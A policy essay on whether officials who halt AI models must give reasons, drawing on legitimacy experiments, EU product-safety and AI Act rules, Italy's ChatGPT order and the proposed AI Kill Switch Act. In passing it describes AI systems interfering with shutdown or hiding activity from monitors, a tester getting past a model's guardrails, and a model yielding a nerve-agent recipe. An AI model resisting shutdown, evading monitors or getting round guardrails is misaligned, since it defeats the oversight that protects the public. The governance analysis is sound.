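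METR's missing evidence would be harder to test. If METR published a hash of its unredacted report, Byrne's committee could check in 2028 that a copy it received matched the report METR finished in 2026. A match would not show that Anthropic had given METR accurate data, that METR had interpreted the data correctly, or that the evidence was enough to support the conclusion. Publishing a hash also doesn't oblige anyone to ever reveal the document. A dishonest forecaster could commit to ten predictions and reveal only the one that came true, so readers need to know how many commitments she made.

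The method could also help people check reasons given after a decision. If the Commerce Department had published the hash of a memorandum on the day it restricted Anthropic's models, members of Congress could have checked in July whether Kessler was giving them the reasons officials had written down in June. They still would not have known whether those were the real reasons, because the officials could have written down a pretext.

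## Experiments on whether explanations win acceptance

In the *AF* case, Lord Phillips warned that a suspect's family and friends will resent an unexplained penalty. Political scientists have tested versions of this prediction, mostly in northern Europe and usually with vignettes, which are short invented stories about a decision. They randomly assign readers to versions of a story that differ by a sentence or two, then ask how acceptable the decision is. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the change in wording is the likely cause.

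In these experiments, explanations helped less often, and by less, than Lord Phillips's remark would suggest.

### Reasons afterwards or an open meeting

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, distinguished between two practices that people usually group together as transparency. Officials can decide in private and publish their reasons afterwards, or they can let people watch them decide. The reviewer who halted the nerve-agent model could safely do only the first.

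De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, used vignettes about decisions at a school to compare giving reasons for a decision with opening the meeting where it was made. Readers were more willing to accept how the school had decided if they learned its reasons, and careful reasons given after a closed meeting were enough to produce this effect. Opening the meeting increased acceptance further only when the participants argued respectfully and rationally.

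De Fine Licht's later paper, *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014), used an experiment with more than a thousand participants to argue that openness does less good when officials are trading off lives or well-being. According to a summary by the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), she concluded that the type and degree of transparency have different effects in different policy areas, so her results about schools may not carry over to dangerous technology. Her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, which brings together five experiments, reports that openness about life-and-death decisions can make the public see them as less legitimate. People may dislike watching officials weigh safety against other things, which a decision to halt an AI model often requires.

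A third experiment, reported in *Transparency actually* (de Fine Licht, 2013), tested whether its 1,099 participants noticed openness at all. Those who thought a decision had been made openly considered it fairer and were more willing to accept it, but they got that impression mainly from what outside sources told them about the process. The process's actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance, so officials may benefit more from a reputation for openness than from being open.

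*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,546 Dutch adults on trust in the agencies that supervise schools, health care and financial markets. One group read only a general description of an agency. The other four groups read that it had given a rule-breaking organisation a second chance, and later that it had imposed a heavy penalty. Of these four, one learned nothing more about the penalty, one learned how the agency had reached its decision, one learned why (to protect vulnerable clients or pupils), and one learned both. Everyone then answered nine questions about how much they trusted the agency.

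Reading about a decision raised trust slightly. The differences between the five groups accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust that the other factors left unexplained. But the group that learned why the agency had acted trusted it no more than the other informed groups did.

The reason raised trust only in the schools case, which participants also found harder than the other two, perhaps because a fine takes money away from the pupils it is meant to protect. An explanation may therefore help most when people cannot easily guess it, which would often be true of an order to switch off a popular AI model. The experiment also understates the value of explaining, because every group got some explanation. Even participants given no reason for the penalty had already read why the agency offered a second chance.

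### People who lost by the decision

Explanations matter most for people who wanted a different decision, since the others have little reason to object. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson (2017), in *Responsiveness Beyond Policy Satisfaction*, asked 975 Swedes for their views on letting more immigrants stay permanently, then told them to imagine that politicians had decided the question. In one version, there was no real public debate beforehand. In another, the politicians said they had followed a wide debate closely. In a third, they had also explained their views. The table shows how much each feature added to people's answers on a scale from 0 to 10, with the other features held constant.

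| | Willingness to comply | Satisfaction with the decision | Trust in the politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision was the one the person wanted | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| Politicians listened | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Politicians listened and explained | 1.0 | 0.3 (could be chance) | 1.3 |

Getting the preferred decision mattered about three times as much for compliance as anything the politicians did beforehand. Listening helped, but adding an explanation made almost no difference. The researchers did not test explaining without listening, so explaining might have a larger effect on its own. The story told readers that the politicians had "explained why they think the way they do", but did not include the explanation. The result therefore shows how much credit people give officials for having explained themselves, and people might give more credit if they read a convincing explanation.

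Losing also affected how people saw the process. People who got the decision they wanted rated the politicians 1.2 points more responsive than those who didn't, even though the stories stated plainly what the politicians had done.

The researchers found something similar in a real dispute, when they surveyed 214 parents who were protesting against a plan to reorganise the schools in a Swedish suburb. Before the council decided, 95% disliked the plan. After months of argument the council compromised and spared some schools, which gave about half of the protesters what they wanted. Afterwards 47% were satisfied. The satisfied parents became happier with local democracy, while the others hardly changed their minds, although both groups had watched the same councillors. The researchers did not record whose school had been spared, so they could not confirm that the satisfied parents were the ones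 who got what they wanted, but the two proportions are similar.

Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, ran 28 experiments on procedures for making decisions, such as a referendum or a ruling by experts. None tested explanations, but they show how hard it is to win over the losing side by any fair procedure. The outcome generally affected acceptance about twice as much as the procedure did. The gap was far wider in a survey of 1,001 Swedes about a local ban on begging. Getting the preferred outcome had an effect of 0.416 on acceptance, while holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to the council had an effect of 0.024, which could be due to chance.

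When a regulator halts a company's model, the company is in the same position as the disappointed parents. A good explanation might help it decide whether to appeal, but probably won't persuade it that the halt was fair.

### Whether any reason will do

*A Matter of Life or Death* (Christensen, Himmelroos and Setälä, 2019) reports an experiment from December 2017, when Finland's parliament was considering a citizens' proposal to legalise euthanasia. The researchers showed 1,243 Finns different accounts of how the decision might be made. The accounts varied in whether politicians, experts or ordinary citizens took part, whether the result was the one the reader wanted, and whether it came with arguments. The researchers measured legitimacy in four ways, including approval of the process and confidence in political decision-making.

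Involving experts made the process seem more legitimate, but giving arguments did not. The arguments may have widened the gap between people who got the result they wanted and those who didn't. The researchers had considered this possibility beforehand, reasoning that someone who opposes a decision may see the arguments for it as more politics. But euthanasia is a hard test for arguments because many people already have firm views on it. An explanation might change more minds about how well an AI model's chemistry filters should work, since few people have firm views on that.

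The content of a reason can still affect how people respond. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* tested reasons for secrecy itself in an experiment. Respondents generally disliked governments negotiating in secret, but they objected less if secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and more if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. An oversight body that withholds its evidence should therefore benefit from giving a good reason. But a dishonest body would benefit too, because a minister who wants to avoid criticism can say that she is protecting sensitive information. Respondents in the experiment did not have to work out whether the government was telling the truth.

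### When secrecy makes a decision look better

Secrecy can also make people more trusting. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. In the second, participants rated the information in government documents as higher quality when the documents were secret.

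The researchers described one of their tests in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* in The New York Times. Participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had since released both papers. The researchers reported that people rate the same information as more accurate and reliable when it is labeled secret, and tend to think national security decisions based on it are wiser and better reasoned.

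Since the information was the same, the label alone must have made the decisions look wiser. Secrecy can therefore make a decision seem more legitimate without improving it. Suppose the testers of the nerve-agent model had accidentally used an old version with no filters. If the reviewer said the halt was based on classified evidence, the public might trust the order more than if she had published the test report, and nobody outside would find the mistake.

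The experiment with the 1995 papers differs importantly from this case because its participants could read the secret material. People who cannot read the evidence might imagine it is even more impressive, or suspect that there isn't any.

In other studies, secrecy reduced public support. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, an experiment in a representative German survey panel, found that support for a policy fell when the negotiations behind it were not transparent. The two sets of results are compatible if people distrust officials who bargain in private but are impressed by classified information. An announcement might then be received better if it mentions "classified test results" than if it mentions private talks between a ministry and a company, even if the decision is the same.

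Officials can also disclose a little information anonymously, without taking responsibility for it. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on military action and argues that remarks by unnamed officials can increase public support for using force, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. If the same is true of regulation, the anonymous briefings about the order against Anthropic's models may have won the government some support.

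### Why acceptance does not show that a decision was right

These experiments measure whether people accept a decision (perceived legitimacy), not whether it deserves acceptance. Christensen and colleagues draw the same distinction, but expect the two to be connected because people are more likely to approve of a system with good features. The connection looks weak in the experiments. Acceptance rose when people got the result they wanted, when somebody told them the process was open, and when the evidence was labelled secret. A bad decision could meet all of these conditions. The psychologist Robert MacCoun, whom Esaiasson and colleagues quote, warned that people's liking for fair procedures leaves them "susceptible to manipulation and exploitation".

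For the same reason, the weak results for explanations do not show that there is no duty to give reasons. The reviewer's reasons serve their purpose if a company uses them to show that she tested the wrong model, even if a survey finds that they made no difference to public trust. In Jerry Mashaw's view, officials owe reasons to the people they coerce whether or not those people come to agree.

Oversight bodies still need some acceptance for practical reasons, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023 when nearly all the staff turned against them.

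### From vignettes to employees, investors and judges

None of these experiments was about AI, and most participants had nothing to gain or lose. In a rare comparison, Esaiasson and colleagues tested the same decision with hypothetical and real money. Swedish high school classes had to choose between giving money to Doctors Without Borders and spending it on a party. Among pupils who only imagined the choice, getting the preferred outcome had an effect on acceptance of just over 0.5. When the researchers gave classes real money, an average of about $290 per class, and had them decide by similar procedures, the effect was between 0.16 and 0.26.

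Pupils who imagined losing seem to have minded more than pupils who actually lost. The comparison is rough, because only 57 and 65 pupils took part in the two imagined versions, and the real classes discussed the choice first. The real stakes were also small, about $14 a pupil. Someone who might lose a job could easily react more strongly than anyone would predict from a vignette.

The Swedish parents are a better guide than vignette readers to how a company's employees would behave, because the parents had a personal stake, knew one another and argued with the council for months. Employees can also compare an official explanation with what they have seen at work and ask their managers for more information, whereas a vignette's reader gets one account and answers once. Because employees can leave together, each person's decision depends partly on what colleagues do. A small difference in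 average acceptance might therefore have no effect, or it might be enough to stop a mass resignation.

Investors use an explanation differently, to predict what the oversight body will do next. An investor may think a halt was fair and still sell her shares if she can't tell whether the next model will be halted too. Questions about trust and willingness to comply do not measure whether an explanation helps investors make that prediction.

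Public opinion is an even poorer predictor of what judges will do, because the law may require reasons even when they don't make people any happier with a decision. Under *State Farm*, an American judge who agrees with an agency's decision may still have to strike it down because the agency did not explain it. Judges could also be too impressed by a secret label, as the readers of the 1995 papers were, but these experiments did not test judges.

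## European law and proposed rules for explaining an AI shutdown

In the European Union, an authority that takes an AI system off the market has to tell the company exactly why. The rule comes from product-safety law, which legislators wrote for goods such as toys and electrical appliances and later extended to AI. The United States has no law written for stopping AI models, but members of Congress, scholars and Anthropic have proposed ways to fill the gap.

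### What a European authority must tell the company

Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) applies to market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and legal. An authority that restricts a product must state "the exact grounds", notify the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge the measure. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

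An authority can delay the hearing in urgent cases, but the article has no exception to the duty to state grounds. A company that has to switch off a model on a Friday evening should still receive the reasons with the order. If the reviewer in the nerve-agent example worked for such an authority, she would have to state which rule the model broke and what the testers had got it to do.

Two provisions extend these rights to AI companies. The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms that Article 18 protects providers of AI systems. Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, gives the same rights to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

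The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Article 93 lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Although this is called a request, a provider that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal powers to halt AI systems.

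The Commission also has a more general duty, under Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, to state the reasons for its legal acts. EU judges expect those reasons to be clear enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. "Necessary and appropriate" is a vague test, so a company would depend heavily on these reasons to find out what the Commission thought was wrong.

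The 2026 amendments took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models were not postponed and have applied since 2 August 2026. European authorities therefore already have to explain a shutdown, although many of the rules they might want to enforce do not apply yet.

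The amendments also cover decisions not to act. If national authorities ask the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, it has four months to tell them either that it intends to act or why it will not. Only the authorities receive this explanation, but regulators rarely have to explain inaction at all.

### How confidentiality limits the explanation

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the confidential information they obtain. This duty covers trade secrets and source code, national security, classified information and the conduct of investigations. Authorities may still exchange information with one another and issue warnings.

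This duty rarely conflicts with Article 18 when the secret belongs to the company, since an authority discloses nothing by telling a company about its own source code. The two conflict when the evidence comes from an intelligence service or from one of the company's employees. Neither article settles which duty prevails. A European court would probably follow *Kadi II*, in which officials had to give specific reasons and support them with evidence that at least the judges could see.

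The 2026 amendments let the Commission write more detailed rules on a company's access to its file and on "negotiated disclosure". In EU competition cases, negotiated disclosure means that companies agree to show confidential documents to a limited group on the other side, often outside lawyers. This resembles the confidentiality rings that British judges have considered, and it could let a few of an AI company's engineers examine evidence that the authority would not send to the whole company.

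None of these provisions gives the public a right to the reasons. Article 17 of the 2019 regulation requires authorities to publish whatever they consider relevant to protecting users, subject to confidentiality. An authority can therefore give the company its full reasons but publish little, leaving everyone else to rely on the company's account, as the FDA did for decades.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

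The best-known European order against an AI product predates the AI Act. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The authority's president issued the order alone because of the urgency, without hearing OpenAI first. The authority published it the next day.

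The order gave four main grounds. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data. It seemed to have no legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. The authority also mentioned a recent fault that had exposed some users' conversations and payment details.

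OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, said it believed it complied with privacy law, and began talks with the authority. On 11 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. The conditions included a notice explaining how the company used people's data, ways for people to object or have false information corrected or deleted, a different legal basis for training, and an age check. OpenAI made changes, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

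In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. The company called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in 2025 and annulled it in March 2026, almost three years after ChatGPT had come back. The authority lost in court despite explaining its case clearly, but its published grounds had been useful long before the annulment. OpenAI learned from them what to change, other developers could see what the authority might object to in their own products, and outsiders could argue about whether a chatbot's mistakes are really a privacy matter.

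This order was much easier to explain than one based on a dangerous capability. Anyone could open ChatGPT and see that it had no age check, and nobody could use that knowledge to hurt people. OpenAI had already announced the fault that exposed users' data. The authority could also publish its conditions, because a demand for an age check reveals nothing harmful, whereas a demand that a company block a particular series of chemistry questions would reveal the questions.

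An authority dealing with a nerve-agent recipe could still copy most of the Italian order. It could name the legal rule, the type of harm, the failed safeguard and the deadline for a reply. But it would have to send the test transcripts and the exact repairs to the company privately, so outsiders, unlike in Italy, could not check the central claim.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the main American bill on stopping AI systems, would not require written findings for the company or the public. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the text Lieu posted, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would have to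 consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence first.

After giving an order, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report stating the determination, the actions ordered and the company's name. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require it to include the evidence. The company would have to tell its users about the order as far as practicable, so the shutdown itself would be hard to keep secret.

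The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could therefore complete the internal appeal without receiving any explanation. It could then ask the D.C. Circuit for review, as long as it filed within 60 days of receiving the order.

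The judges might require more than the bill does. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, but the bill does not exempt these orders, so a court could probably send back an order that the Secretary had not explained. But that would take weeks or months. Congress could fix much of this problem by requiring the Secretary to give the company the determination and the facts behind it along with the order.

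The bill also has a gap that would push officials towards less open powers. It covers an incident only if the system interferes with a shutdown, hides what it is doing from monitors, pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or behaves in an unintended way that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Events during structured testing do not count. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the order against Anthropic's models, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But the known complaint about Fable 5 was that a tester had got past its guardrails, which does not seem to fit the bill's definition.

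The nerve-agent model would not qualify either, as long as only testers had obtained the recipe. An official wanting to stop it before anyone died would have to use another power, and export-control law would still let her act without giving reasons. The bill had not become law by early October, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Proposals for a fuller explanation

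Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system or service. None fully specifies when a stopped system may resume. He proposes that an agency should be able to order cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to interrupt an AI system's activity to prevent serious and imminent harm. The table compares what the company would receive under his proposal, the European rule and the American bill.

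| | Article 18 (EU) | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons with the order | The exact grounds | Not required | Required |
| Chance to object | Beforehand, or as soon as possible afterwards | Within 48 hours afterwards | Prompt review |
| Expiry date | None | None | A short period, unless officials show again that the order is necessary |
| Conditions for return | Not required | Not required | Required, along with who may certify that the company has met them |

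The expiry date would make the duty to give reasons harder to evade, because an official who wanted to renew the order would have to justify it by a known date. An official who can leave an order in place indefinitely has little reason to improve a weak explanation. Other developers would also learn from stated conditions which safeguards the authority wants, which they could not learn from the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June.

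The developer usually knows most about its model, but it also has the strongest interest in keeping the model running. Perez therefore wants the authority deciding on a stop to see the developer's test results and compare them with evidence from other sources, including whistleblowers, outside evaluators, and the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use the system. If an organisation using the system produced credible evidence of danger, a European authority would have to investigate and issue a reasoned decision within a fixed period. He would protect confidential material much as Article 78 does, but would not let a company block scrutiny just by labelling something sensitive.

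Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping a record of how each decision was made. They designed the proposal mainly for AI companies' own choices, such as whether to release a model, but a regulator could use it for a shutdown. Before anyone acts, the decision-maker would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be stopped and undone. The outcome would be added later. Officials could classify the record's contents but not its existence. An independent supervisor would read the full record, while the public would get only a summary, with a reason and a time limit for anything left out.

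Under this arrangement, Congress would have known that a dated record of the June order existed and who had made the decision, even if the technical evidence stayed secret. But the summary that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe covers who decided, whether anyone objected and what happened, and need not include the reason for the decision. A regulator that adopted their model would have to add the standard it applied and the harm it feared. Otherwise, the public would learn why officials kept information secret but not why they acted. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

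Another approach is to require companies to get a licence before releasing a model. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether this would survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government blocks speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher think that a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, probably do not count as protected speech. Even if releasing a model were protected speech, they expect courts to accept a licensing system that gives companies enough procedural protection.

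Those protections usually force officials to explain themselves. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must quickly go to court and prove the ban is justified. An AI regulator under the same rule would have to give a judge its reasons within days. If Mark and Scher are right about weights, however, the Constitution may not require this for AI models, in which case Congress would have to write the requirement into the licensing law.

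They expect a much harder fight over classifying AI research. The government would have to show that publishing a paper posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 2011, the US government only advised the journals to withhold the bird flu methods, but an order would probably have faced this test. Officials could hardly pass it without describing the danger to a judge in detail.

Anthropic's proposal, the shortest, appears in its statement on the June order. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As a likely target of such orders, Anthropic has an interest in limiting them, but the same standard would help any developer. "Transparent" is the least precise of these words, because a process could be open to the company but not to anyone else.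 The Center for American Progress goes further on transparency. It would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overrule him.

### Would these rules work in an emergency?

A duty to give reasons could delay urgent decisions. Mark and Scher warn that American administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, but they are mostly concerned with making rules and approving models, which can take months. A short statement of grounds takes far less time. The Italian authority acted urgently and still published its reasons within a day. US officials described the suspected bypass to Anthropic verbally in June, so they could have included a paragraph about it in their letter.

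Hearing the company beforehand takes much longer. If the Commerce Department had followed the ordinary European timetable from 12 June, Anthropic would have had until at least 26 June to respond, four days before the department lifted its controls. This is why Article 18 lets an authority hear the company afterwards. Even a paragraph of reasons may sometimes have to wait, for example if an AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers. Officials could then give the order by telephone and write down the reasons the same evening.

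Reasons written in a hurry may turn out to be wrong, and officials may be tempted to defend them anyway. The law should let officials correct a mistake openly by making a new, dated decision. Perez's expiry date would give them a regular occasion to do so.

### Leaks

Every additional reader makes a leak more likely, and some secrets would do unacceptable harm if they leaked even once. Sending the company the grounds for the shutdown adds little risk unless those grounds could identify a source. In that case, the authority should send the company a gist and let a judge see the rest.

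Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record of a decision may also describe a weakness, so they would keep the evidence with the supervisor. Their time limit on secrecy works well for a fault that engineers can repair in a month, but badly for a nerve-agent recipe, which will be just as dangerous in twenty years. For secrets like that, the end of the period should lead to a new review of whether to keep the secret, rather than automatic publication.

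### Defensive reasons

Officials who expect a lawsuit may write reasons that are hard to challenge because they contain so little. President Obama's order to Ralls repeated the words of the statute, and so did the Pentagon's notices to Anthropic. A rule that only requires "reasons" would probably produce more reasons like these. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect AI companies to answer the questions the researchers themselves pose with text that is fluent, plausible and impossible to check.

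They would count an answer only if it included a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop that somebody had used or tested (or an admission that nobody had). They also want anyone who calls a system safe to say what would show it to be unsafe. A regulator could do the same for a shutdown by naming the version of the model it tested, the result, the limit the result exceeded, and a finding that would change its mind. If the limit was secret, the regulator could give that part only to the company or a judge. Boilerplate would be easy to spot because it would leave out some of these items.

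Having to give specific reasons might also make officials too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. An official whose name is on the order may decline to halt a dangerous model for fear of losing in court, or halt a safe one for fear of being blamed for a disaster. Reviewers can reduce this pressure by judging her on whether she disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered objections, rather than on how things turned out. They should review decisions to leave a model running in the same way, because otherwise the safest choice for an official would be to do nothing.

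### Judges who are not engineers

Few judges can tell whether an AI model's chemistry instructions would work. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1991 that when officials have wide discretion over technical questions, fair procedure and adequate reasons matter even more, because judges have little else with which to check the decision. In that case, a university in Munich had imported an electron microscope from Japan and wanted an exemption from customs duty. The Commission refused after consulting a group of experts who did not know enough about the university's field, and the Court struck down the refusal.

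A judge can apply this to a model without understanding chemistry. She can ask whether the testers used the version on sale, whether the people who interpreted the results were qualified, whether the authority considered blocking one kind of question instead of the whole model, and whether it answered the company's best objection. She would catch many mistakes this way, but not errors of scientific judgement that competent people had made carefully.

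Outside experts could catch some of those errors if they had access to the evidence. The AI Act's scientific panel can warn the AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Perez notes that the panel cannot force a company to give it access and must rely on the Commission for that. He would give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models, dispute findings and get an answer from the supervising authority. That would help companies as well as the public, since an independent expert could find that the authority had stopped a model for a bad reason.
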